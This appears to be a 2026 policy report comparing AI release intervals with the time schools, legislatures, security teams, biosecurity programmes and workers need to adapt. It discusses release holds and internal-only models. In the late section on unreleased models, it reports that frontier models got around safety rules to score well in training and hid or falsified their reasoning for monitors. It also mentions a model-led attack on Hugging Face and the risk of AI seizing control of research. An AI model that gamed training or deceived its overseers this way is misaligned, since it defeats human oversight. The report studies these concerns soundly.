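American states can also move faster than the EU. New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act, which covers the largest AI developers, on 27 March 2025 and passed it on 12 June, as BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025) records. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and signed it in December only after legislators had agreed to change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, a year after the bill's introduction.

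From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, down from $10 million in the original bill. The whole process will have taken 21 months. The legislature debated the bill for only 11 weeks, the governor signed it six months later, and companies then got a year to prepare.

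A fairer starting date for Illinois's law than January 2025, when a senator filed Senate Bill 315, is 3 February 2026, when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed a separate frontier AI bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Senate passed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* shows that SB 315 was originally about predatory lending and that senators replaced its entire text with AI rules in May 2026. The governor signed it on 6 July. The largest developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from January 2027, 11 months after Edly-Allen filed SB3261. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives them until January 2028 to publish a safety framework and hire independent auditors.

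Illinois acted quickly partly because it had other laws to copy. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the law as modelled on those of California and New York, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. The new part, a yearly audit, was the most disputed. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements without national standards. A similar problem delayed the EU's high-risk duties, and Illinois has allowed 18 months to solve its own.

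The date a law's first duty takes effect is also an early one to choose as the end of adaptation. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped to shape the Illinois law, points out that auditors will check whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company could pass the audit and still release a risky model. Illinois must publish its first yearly report on the law, with any changes it recommends, by January 2029. At its 2026 pace, OpenAI would release about 16 models between the law's signing and that report.

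### Counting the generations

The whole numbers in the names of OpenAI's main models give a rough count of frontier generations. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

| Law | First text | First duties | Main duties | Time from first text to main duties | New generations by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | April 2021 | February 2025 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | 3 |
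| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 | 21 months | 2 |
| Illinois SB 315 | February 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | 23 months | 1 |

The count leaves out some of the changes that matter most to lawmakers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, discuss SB 1047, a California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The governor vetoed it in September 2024, the same month OpenAI previewed o1, one of the first reasoning models. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at maths and coding, although OpenAI had almost certainly trained it with less computing power than the threshold. A law that relied on the threshold would have missed an important advance within weeks.

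Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI research or computing, because a company changes less from year to year than its models do. Illinois moved partly towards regulating companies by placing its heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, but it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models. The threshold counts the computing used in later rounds of training, which the newer methods rely on, but not the computing a model uses to answer questions.

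The Illinois law also requires developers to publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. Where lawmakers can write rules like this that also cover future models, a new generation adds little to their work. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI were a harder case, because ChatGPT made people want a kind of rule that the Commission had not proposed.

Policymakers who pass AI laws early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma". Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. The replacement relies mainly on notices to the public, and the privacy group EPIC complained that it dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends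 No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Congress could also override the newer state laws. A pending bill would stop states from adding certain duties for AI developers, although one of its sponsors wants to keep state laws that are stricter than the federal one.

### Writing a fix and installing it

Security teams work in days and weeks rather than years. They depend on the software's maker to write a fix for a flaw, and then on everyone who uses the software to install it.

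Researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately before they tell the public. The delay gives the maker time to fix the flaw before criminals learn of it, and the prospect of publication gives the maker a reason to hurry. The customary deadline is 90 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers that long to release a fix. If they meet the deadline, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, so that users have time to install the fix. When attackers are already using a flaw, Project Zero allows seven days. It reported that makers took 52 days on average to fix flaws in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018.

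Installing fixes is often slower. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a fix came out to repair half of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers have exploited. After a year, 8% were still open. The 2025 edition found that during the year organisations fully fixed only about 54% of the listed flaws in equipment that connects a company's network to the internet, such as firewalls. The median fix took 32 days.

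Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, estimated that the average time between the release of a fix and an attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Of the 138 exploited flaws it studied from 2023, attackers had used 97 before any fix existed. Subtracting Mandiant's figure from Verizon's suggests that organisations are exposed for about seven weeks in half of cases, but this is a rough estimate because the two figures cover different sets of flaws. Both predate the models of 2026, which have probably made attackers faster still.

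Installing a software fix everywhere can take far longer than writing it. In November 2021 a researcher reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a small piece of logging software built into thousands of products. The volunteers who maintain it released a first fix in about two weeks, but the American government's Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer, because many organisations did not know which of their products contained Log4j. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted at least 80 of England's 236 hospital trusts, 59 days after Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw it exploited.

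AI has so far sped up mainly the first job. In the August 2025 final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, automated systems found 54 of 70 planted flaws and fixed 43 of them, taking an average of 45 minutes to submit a fix. Brockman's hour of repairs to his own website is a smaller example. He could install the fixes at once because nobody depended on the site.

Before updating a scanner's software, a hospital has to check that the update won't stop the scanner working, choose a time when doctors can do without it, and sometimes wait for the manufacturer to approve the change. This caution is reasonable, since a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024, including some in hospitals. AI can help with parts of this work, such as listing which machines run an old version, but hospitals also have to pay for spare equipment and staff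 to cover for a machine that is out of use.

Faster fixing can make it harder to keep systems up to date. If AI finds ten times as many flaws, software makers release many more updates, and a hospital with two technicians falls further behind in installing them. Browsers avoid this by updating themselves, so most users get a large batch of Firefox fixes without doing anything, but equipment that controls water pumps seldom updates itself.

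The 90-day period that software makers commonly get to fix a reported flaw before it is made public now looks too long. If AI can write a fix in an hour, makers need far less time, and the wait gives attackers with similar AI tools three months to find the same flaw. But a shorter period would help the slowest users only if they could install the fix sooner, and attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw.

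### Screening DNA and making vaccines

Biological defences have published timetables too, and one is far behind schedule. Companies make synthetic DNA to order for researchers, and those that screen orders check whether the sequence belongs to a dangerous virus or toxin and whether the customer has a legitimate use for it. In the Brookings collection that opens with an essay by Chan, *AI risks from non-state actors*, the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon recommends screening the people who use this technology. He also explains that biology is hard to police because laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that makes other weapons programmes easier to monitor.

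The American government first published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. In 2024 the White House science office told researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen. The rule was due to apply from 26 April 2025, with finer checks from October 2026 that could recognise sequences of 50 DNA letters instead of 200. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the office to revise or replace the rule within 90 days. The deadline passed in August without a new version. The California bill that OpenAI supports would make screening compulsory through state law.

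The rule was planned to start fourteen and a half years after the first guidance, although many of the largest suppliers were already screening voluntarily. The technology existed, and screening an order costs little compared with the harm it might prevent. The main obstacle was getting a government to settle on a rule and keep it, and more money or better AI would have done little to help with that.

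The 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days of identifying a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, proposed it in 2021, and the leaders of the G7 countries backed it that June. For Covid-19, Britain authorised the Pfizer vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published, which was much faster than for any earlier vaccine.

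Design took very little of that time. Moderna settled the design of its own vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the genome in January 2020, and gave it to the first volunteer on 16 March. Its large trial started on 27 July and produced results in November. AI that designs vaccines faster could therefore save only a day or two for a virus like this one, though it might save much more for viruses that scientists understand less well. CEPI hopes to save months by testing vaccines in people for each of the main virus families, and getting trial sites and factories ready, before an outbreak begins.

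Progress so far suggests that vaccine trials can start quickly when the preparation has been done. When Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, on 30 January 2025, doctors began a vaccine trial four days later because a candidate vaccine already existed. The trial did not show how long a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus would take. Some preparation has also been cut back. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Pfizer and Moderna made.

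### From weeks to decades

The table puts these times next to those for workers and schools. The figures for workers come from earlier shocks, not from AI.

| Domain | Adaptation time | What limits it | Would money or AI tools shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| School rules on chatbots | Weeks | A decision by the school or district | Hardly, since it is already short |
| Training teachers to use AI | Nearly half of US school districts after two years | Trainers and teachers' time | Money would; AI might help with materials |
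| New national curriculum, England | Over four years to the first lesson | Consultation, exams and textbooks | Slightly |
| Displaced workers | 14–18 years for half to move or retire | Skills, and openings in growing jobs | Retraining money helps some workers; the effect of AI is unknown |
| State AI law | 11–21 months to the first duty | Negotiation, and notice for companies | Slightly |
| EU AI Act | Over 5 years to enforcement on general-purpose models; over 7 to the last high-risk duties | Negotiation, standards and regulators' staff | Money would help with staff and standards |
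| Writing a software fix | 52 days on average in 2021; under an hour for some AI systems | Programmers' time | AI already has |
| Installing a software fix | About 55 days for half; years for the last few | Testing, downtime and old equipment | Money would; AI partly |
| Compulsory DNA screening, US | Over 14 years and unfinished | Political agreement | Hardly |
| Vaccine for a new virus | 326 days for Covid-19; the goal is 100 | Trials and manufacturing | Money spent in advance would; AI mainly in design |

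AI tools help most with steps that were fairly short to begin with, such as writing a fix or designing a vaccine. Money helps most with steps delayed by a shortage of staff or equipment. Neither helps much with steps that depend on people reaching agreement, which account for several of the longest times in the table.

No single release interval fits this range. OpenAI's average gap of 57 days in 2026 is already about as long as organisations took to install fixes for half of the flaws that Verizon studied. A year would have been long enough for the Covid-19 vaccine and the first duty in Illinois, but not for New York's law. The last of the EU's high-risk duties would have needed more than seven years. At the rate Lehr and Restrepo estimated, half of the workers in routine jobs would need 26 years to find equally good work. Any interval that developers would accept would be too short for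 most of the adaptations in the table, while one long enough for workers would make hospitals and schools wait decades for improvements they could absorb in months.

Averaging the adaptation times would be no better, because time saved by a security team doesn't help a state legislature, and each new model affects different rows of the table. A model that writes better legal summaries, for example, may change a clerk's job without changing the biological risks.

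The times in the table also start from different events. Verizon's run from when a vendor releases a fix, CEPI's from when scientists identify a virus, and those for legislatures from when somebody files a bill. None of them starts when a company releases an AI model. Whether a vaccine for a new virus takes 326 days or 100 depends on work done years before the outbreak, so for vaccines the date of the next AI release matters less than whether governments have paid for that work.

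## Whether adaptation continues while a model is held back

How much holding back a model helps society adapt depends on what kind of adaptation is still needed. During a hold, people can catch up with models already on sale and prepare for forecast capabilities, for example by funding vaccine research. They cannot learn by using the model being held back, so a teacher cannot work out how to teach with it until it is released. Adaptation also needs political action, which a hold may delay because politicians tend to act while a problem feels urgent.

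### What people can do during a hold

Institutions continue adapting to released models while a new one is held back. A school district still training its teachers to use 2024 models is not set back if OpenAI delays its next model, and the delay helps a little because the training materials stay current for longer. The district would catch up without the delay too. The delay only means it doesn't have to adapt to another new model in the meantime, which matters most to institutions that can make only one change at a time, such as examination boards.

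Preparation can continue if people know what to prepare for. A hospital can defend itself against a new model without using it, but it needs to know, for example, that the model can break into networks like its own. During a hold, the developer may be the only organisation able to tell it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a paper on models that companies use in-house, sorts the information they should publish into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance. The hospital most needs the information about capabilities.

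This kind of preparation is weak because the developer decides how much to reveal. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. METR compared it with a private version and other internal data, and found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone who planned from the public report would probably have expected the next models later than they came. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company's redactions to METR's findings by saying that details of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That is a reason to keep research methods private, but a company can say what a model does without explaining how it built it.

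People can't learn by using a model they have no access to. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post, ranks the ways outsiders can fall behind a company's own staff. The worst is the company never releasing its best models, followed by releasing them late, and then by releasing them with safeguards that block requests its staff can make. A delay does less damage than permanent secrecy because people can still learn afterwards, but it doesn't shorten the learning. An accountant who needs three months to find out which of a model's answers to distrust will need three months whenever she starts. A longer interval between releases helps her only by giving her more time with each model before the next one replaces it.

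Political pressure is the hardest to predict. Lawmakers seem to respond to what the public can use, since the EU's negotiators added rules for general-purpose models to the AI Act only after ChatGPT came out. If OpenAI had kept ChatGPT private, the negotiators might not have added those rules.

But an unreleased model can still make news. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI revealed that one more powerful than Astra had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The next day Lehane announced OpenAI's support for four California bills, some of which the company had previously declined to endorse, citing the recent jump in capabilities. Astra had begun to reach customers by then, so OpenAI's shift doesn't show that an unreleased model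 alone can change anyone's position.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 was the first well-known language model to be held back from release. OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a piece of text in fairly fluent English, in February 2019 but at first released only a small version. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. According to The Blaze, OpenAI had warned that people could use GPT-2 to mass-produce propaganda or misleading text. OpenAI also said it wanted to give researchers time to discuss what such models would mean, and to see how people used each version before releasing the next.

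Some researchers used the delay to study the model. A Cornell University team surveyed people on how believable they found its writing, and the Middlebury Institute examined whether extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's output. In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, two recent Brown University graduates announced that they had reproduced it with about $50,000 of cloud computing. By the time OpenAI released the full model, other groups had released larger language models, and OpenAI said it was going ahead mainly as a test case of staged release. Withholding the full model therefore did little after about six months.

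During the nine months, a small number of specialists did research, some at OpenAI's invitation. Everyone else could try the smaller versions, so learning by use slowed but didn't stop. There is little sign of wider adaptation, and people find it hard to prepare for a danger that nobody can yet describe. Schools had no reason to rethink homework for a model that became incoherent after a few paragraphs, and when ChatGPT arrived three years later, New York's first response was to block it. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi describes the delay as a general precaution, reasonable at the time, over a model that turned out to be harmless.

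### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it refused to release the model publicly until it had safeguards to control its most dangerous capabilities, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reports. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for such capabilities, told Axios that Mythos could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" that the best human researchers would struggle to find, and that it could also write the exploits.

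Anthropic gave the model to a group of organisations under the name Project Glasswing. The Blaze lists Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Palo Alto Networks, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation among them. They received $100 million in credits for using it, according to R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured*. Most of these organisations make or maintain things that many others depend on, so a single repair at Cisco can protect thousands of its customers. But a hospital still has to install the repair, which often takes weeks.

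The public evidence of what defenders achieved is mainly Anthropic's own account. The company said that Mythos had found thousands of vulnerabilities in a matter of weeks, including some in major operating systems, as RTÉ's *Fail Safe* reported. That figure covers only flaws found, so it doesn't show how many of them software makers fixed or how many computers received the fixes. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that Anthropic gave no false-positive rate for its cyber benchmarks, meaning how often the model reports a flaw that isn't there. Anthropic also published no comparison with the tools that security teams already use to scan code. thezvi took Anthropic's word because it had shown some of the bugs publicly and because some of the world's largest technology and security firms had joined the project, which would have backfired quickly if the model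 didn't work. That is a good reason to think the model found real flaws, but we can learn little from it about how many the hold gave people time to fix.

While Anthropic was holding Mythos Preview back, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. On the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error, according to R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5*. Mythos had a clearer lead in ExploitGym, a test on 898 real flaws, where it wrote 157 working exploits of the intended kind and GPT-5.5 wrote 120. OpenAI reserved a separate cyber version of GPT-5.5 for authorised users, so ordinary customers presumably could not get all of this ability. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* says some people had reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos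 itself.

Besides defence, Anthropic may have had another reason to hold the model back. R&D World suggests that the company was short of computing power and already struggling to serve its existing customers. If that contributed to the delay, the length of the hold may be weak evidence of how long defenders needed.

Holding Mythos Preview back interrupted very little learning for most people. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, it scored 158.3 and Claude Opus 4.8, which went on general sale on 28 May, scored 155.5. If the index rises 15 points a year, the public was about ten weeks behind, although Anthropic calculated the scores from only 11 benchmarks. The gap was much larger in cybersecurity. With safeguards off, Mythos wrote a full working exploit for 70.8% of the targets in a Firefox test, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Office workers could learn most of what they would have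 learned from Mythos by using Opus 4.8, but security technicians outside Glasswing could not practise against the attacks they most needed to understand.

### GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions

OpenAI took this separation further with Astra. It slowed the model's release in August, and on 1 September it said Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI would soon release the model broadly, but would at first give only trusted testers its most powerful cyber capabilities. Ordinary users such as teachers and accountants therefore waited about a month longer than they might have before they could start learning by using the model.

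OpenAI assigned the rating itself, under a framework it was rewriting at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. The British institute's later tests on its hardened network gave independent evidence that the danger was real. Those tests do not show what the trusted testers repaired, so outsiders depend on the developer for that information, as they do with Mythos.

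Defenders outside the group could prepare only as well as their information allowed, and the institute did not publish its results until December. Publishing the results earlier would have given them more time to prepare without giving anyone outside the group access to the restricted functions.

### The lead that builds up inside a company

Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally from 24 February, six weeks before the public heard of it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that companies normally use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. If training continues during that time, the next public model can be a much larger step.

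At Epoch's rate of 15 index points a year, the step between releases is about 1.7 points if they are six weeks apart and about 6.9 if they are 24 weeks apart. But Anthropic has recently progressed faster on its own version of the index, at about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment based on METR's chart.

| Gap between releases | Step at 15 points a year | Step at 29 points a year |
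|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.7 points | 3.3 points |
| 12 weeks | 3.5 points | 6.7 points |
| 24 weeks | 6.9 points | 13.4 points |

Even at the slower rate, a 24-week gap would produce a step more than twice as large as any in Epoch's data for the first half of 2026. OpenAI warns about the drawback of such large steps in its argument for a gradual transition.

The calculation assumes that the developer releases its newest model when the wait ends. If it instead releases the model it held back, then later ones in order and at the usual intervals, each step stays the same size and the public stays a fixed number of weeks behind. A developer can also release weaker models during the wait. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos scores, estimates that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. The public did not encounter all of that progress at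 once, because Anthropic released Opus 4.7, at 154.1 points, and then Opus 4.8 while Mythos Preview stayed restricted.

Anthropic's internal lead has nevertheless been substantial. It finished training three unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The company described Model 2 as exploratory and had no plans to release it, but staff used it "heavily" for coding, for work by AI agents and for generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

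Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* (24 November) compares the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the best public model on each day from late February to late September. The internal model was about 5 points ahead on average, or 5.4 counting the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable. Five points is about 17 weeks of progress at 15 points a year, or nine weeks at 29. The lead varied considerably, and dprkay finds gaps of only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks, between two of the unreleased models and public models of the same date. All of these figures come from METR's chart, which uses scores that Anthropic calculated.

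During those months, Anthropic's staff were learning by using its unreleased models. In informal polls and interviews, those with the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they were without AI, twice the figure staff had given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. People are poor judges of their own productivity, so these figures are better evidence of enthusiasm than of output. But they suggest that a few thousand people were adapting to models that nobody else could try.

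Even if those models had been released, outsiders could still have seen much less of what they can do than the companies that built them. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes an Anthropic research run that produced 31 million tokens, the word fragments used to measure AI output, in 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit could get about 3 million in the same time.

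### Should companies use only the models they release?

Brinton concludes that AI companies should be allowed to use only publicly released models in their own research. He wants the public to be able to see how far AI has advanced, and thinks that secret leads intensify the race between companies. In his view, the rule would preserve the companies' revenue and the American lead over China, though he accepts that it would not be enough on its own to control the pace.

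*Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the blog AI Futures Notes, had made a similar argument in June. It tentatively recommends that developers not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use. The main risk it describes is that an AI system with bad goals, or a small group of people, could gain control of AI research before anyone outside understood what was happening. But it also argues that a large gap between internal and public models makes it harder for society to understand and react to the technology. In a footnote, it goes as far as Brinton does on models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, recommending that companies ideally release them before using them in that research.

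The post acknowledges that early release has drawbacks. Its author thinks a delay probably reduces misuse over weeks or months, but is unsure about the next one to five years. Release also lets competitors use the new model to speed up their own research, which may be the largest drawback. The author would still have released Mythos soon after training, and thinks that giving it only to selected partners forgoes most of the benefits of a public release. That judgement concerns broad public awareness, and it needn't contradict the case for restricting access to cyber functions, where the aim is for a few organisations to repair software that everyone uses.

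Under Brinton's rule, Anthropic would have had to choose in February between selling Mythos to the public and keeping it out of its own research. A company that valued the research enough might release a model it thought unsafe, and defenders would lose their head start. The rule would also need an exception for safety testing, and inspectors would have to tell testing apart from research.

The rule also fits badly with longer intervals. To use Models 2, 3 and 4 as it did, Anthropic would have had to release three more models between July and October. Each step would have been smaller, but schools and firms would have had more releases to deal with. The rule would lead to longer intervals only if companies chose slower research over such frequent releases.

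*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes a narrower rule, under which a company using a model internally must also offer it to researchers at rival companies, and perhaps to trusted outside testers. Companies would then gain less from racing to automate their research. Outside testers might also have spotted problems in the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. According to the essay, though, the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first by letting companies that had fallen behind catch up. The rule would help people forecast what is coming, but a teacher would still be unable to practise using the model.

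### Models that may never come out

On 24 November Axios, citing more than two dozen sources, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were questioning whether their most capable models could safely be released at all, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. The models had learned to get around safety rules to score well in training. Some also hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Employees were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

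They worry about whether anyone can control the models. This matters for adaptation because such a hold may have no end date, and the models would still affect a society that could not use them. An unreleased OpenAI model had already helped produce proofs for hundreds of mathematical problems, and unreleased models were involved in the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* describes a compromise under discussion, in which customers would get limited access through particular business, scientific and mathematical applications. Scientists could then learn by using the models, but only within the applications that the companies chose to build.

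Commercial motives could also keep models private. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* argues that a company whose AI speeds up its own research has a strong incentive to keep competitors from using it. It adds that the gap between private and public models may therefore widen, and some systems may never be released. If a company said it was waiting to let society adapt, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether that was the real reason.

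The reaction to the Axios report is the best evidence so far that political pressure can continue while a model is held back. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar urged his fellow Democrats to make oversight of AI companies a priority, and that Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year. Both were alarmed by models that hardly anyone outside the companies had used. But a day of strong statements is still far from a law, and the politicians heard about the models because employees talked to reporters, which no government can count on.

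### Delaying release but not research

Many people who favour caution would still let the research go ahead. A columnist in Observer argued in the autumn of 2026 that investment in chips, data centres and new models should continue, and that companies should only be more careful about when they make a model widely available. The columnist compared this to medicine, where laboratories constantly develop compounds that could be dangerous, but the compounds must pass a well-defined system of tests before they reach pharmacies. Government regulators could run equivalent tests for AI, or companies could agree on common standards and pay independent evaluators to apply them. The columnist expects this to control the pace of release without necessarily slowing development, so the United States could keep its lead.

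This is a reasonable way to handle a fault that would harm the customer, such as a medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice. The comparison with drugs is weaker for AI that companies use to do research, because an unreleased model can help its maker develop the next one, while a heart drug awaiting approval does not. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published by METR in January 2025, makes a related objection to relying on tests before release. It argues that such tests suit products like cars and toys, where the main risk is to the consumer, but that an AI model can also do harm before any consumer has it.

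The columnist leaves out that doctors test a drug on volunteers and then on larger groups of patients before it reaches pharmacies, and that regulators rely mainly on the results. The nearest equivalent in AI is restricted access, where one group of schools or firms uses a model early and publishes what went wrong. Glasswing did something similar for security, but its members looked for software flaws and did not study how ordinary staff would cope with the model.

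A company can also wait before it trains a model. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. It also said it had delayed pretraining a recent model to strengthen security. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model, and delaying it postpones the company's own use of the model as well as everyone else's, so it does not add to the company's lead.

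## Slowing the technology or slowing its use: what economic models show

When Anthropic delayed pretraining, it slowed the technology itself. A government could instead slow the technology's use, for example with a tax. Economists have compared such measures by modeling a new technology and the harm it may do while people adjust, then working out what a government that cared about everyone would choose. None of the models includes a schedule of AI releases, so we have to infer what each result implies for the time between releases.

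### Taxing automation or slowing its progress

Lehr and Restrepo's model assumes that workers leave declining jobs slowly, at 2.7% a year, the rate they estimated for routine work. In the model, the economy is a set of islands, each representing one kind of job. On some islands, such as data entry, a machine becomes able to do the work and gets cheaper each year. Wages there fall too, because employers won't pay a clerk more than the machine would cost. Workers on the other islands gain because goods get cheaper. The clerks also gain once they have moved to another island, but they earn less until then.

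A tax on machines that replace workers slows the fall in those workers' pay. If a machine does for 80 cents what a clerk used to do for a dollar, her pay for that work falls to 80 cents. A 10% tax raises the machine's price to 88 cents, and her pay rises to 88 cents too. The government shares the revenue equally among all households. Slower technical progress could also have kept the machine's price at 88 cents, and the clerk would have earned the same.

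A tax on automation and slower technical progress can both raise the price of automation, but the extra money goes to different places. Suppose firms would automate 100 batches of data entry at $1 each, but only 90 at $1.10. If a 10% tax raises the price, firms pay $9 more for the 90 batches, and the government returns that $9 to the public. The only loss is on the ten batches that firms no longer automate. Automating those was worth between $1 and $1.10 a batch to the firms, so the loss averages 5 cents a batch, or 50 cents in total. If the price is $1.10 because engineers made less progress, the extra $9 pays for electricity and equipment, and nobody gets it back. The total loss is then $9.50.

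The gap is proportionally wider for small changes. A 1% tax would waste about half a cent, while a 1% shortfall in progress would waste almost a dollar. In simplified form, the change in society's welfare is:

- with a tax: τ × Δm + D
- with slower progress: −s × m + D

Here *m* is what firms spend on the machines, Δm is the change in that spending (a negative number), τ is the tax rate, *s* is the shortfall in the machines' productivity, and *D* is the benefit of moving income towards displaced workers. When τ is close to zero, the first term is almost zero, so *D* makes a small tax worthwhile. Slower progress costs *s* × *m* from the start, so it is worthwhile only if *D* is larger than *s* × *m*.

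Lehr and Restrepo estimate that the best tax on automating American routine jobs was 7.5–10% between 1985 and 1995, then declined to as little as 1% by 2020. In their detailed results, the starting rate ranges from 7% to 16%, depending on whether workers can save, borrow and share the risk of being stuck in affected jobs. Without a tax, automation left workers in those jobs 1–3% worse off over their lifetimes and everyone else 8% better off. The best tax would have improved the affected workers' position by 2–4 percentage points and reduced everyone else's gain by 1–2 points.

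They then tested slower progress with no tax in place, so that the technology advances at half the speed but reaches the same final level. Welfare falls by the equivalent of 0.42% of consumption for automation, and by 0.05% in the same exercise for Chinese imports. If the government has already set the best tax, faster progress always helps, because the government can keep the technology expensive by taxing it if it wants a gentler transition.

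Their theory allows for exceptions. Without a tax, slower progress is more likely to help if displaced workers lose a lot of income and move slowly, and if the technology improves fastest at the beginning. The automation they studied spread over two decades. AI that did most of its damage within two or three years would be closer to the exception, but nobody has estimated the model for that case.

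A release hold is more like slower progress than like a tax, because customers go without the better model and the government collects no revenue to redistribute. Most firms adopt slowly, so a short hold would do little harm but also protect few workers.

One of their results does favour waiting. If workers can save, the best policy blocks almost all automation for about five years and then allows it gradually. This costs little because firms spend little on automation early on, and it gives workers time to save before their pay falls. Lehr and Restrepo compare it to announcing a technology and committing to deploy it gradually six years later. The announcement is essential because workers who don't know that a developer is holding back a model have no reason to save. A single developer would also struggle to make such a promise, since a competitor could release a similar model in the meantime.

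The tax also has practical problems. The best rate differs between jobs. In the version of the model where workers can borrow and share risks, the best rate in 1996 was 4.5% for machines that replaced clerks and 6.1% for those that replaced production workers. The argument also covers only technology that replaces people. The same language model may replace one customer's clerk and help another customer's lawyer, and a tax office would have to tell these uses apart. If the government could identify the displaced workers, it could pay them directly, and in the model it would then need no tax.

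### The same gain at once or over seven years

Lehr and Restrepo vary how fast a technology improves, while Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, keep the improvement the same and vary how long it takes to reach workplaces. Esposito and Zhang both work at micro1, an AI company, and Esposito is also at Northeastern University.

In their model, a firm gives a task to AI when computing, plus the human time to check and correct the result, costs less than having a person do the whole task. Suppose a person takes an hour and earns $30, while AI needs $5 of computing and 20 minutes of checking. AI then costs $15, so the firm switches. An AI model that used half as much computing would lower the cost only to $12.50, because checking would still cost $10.

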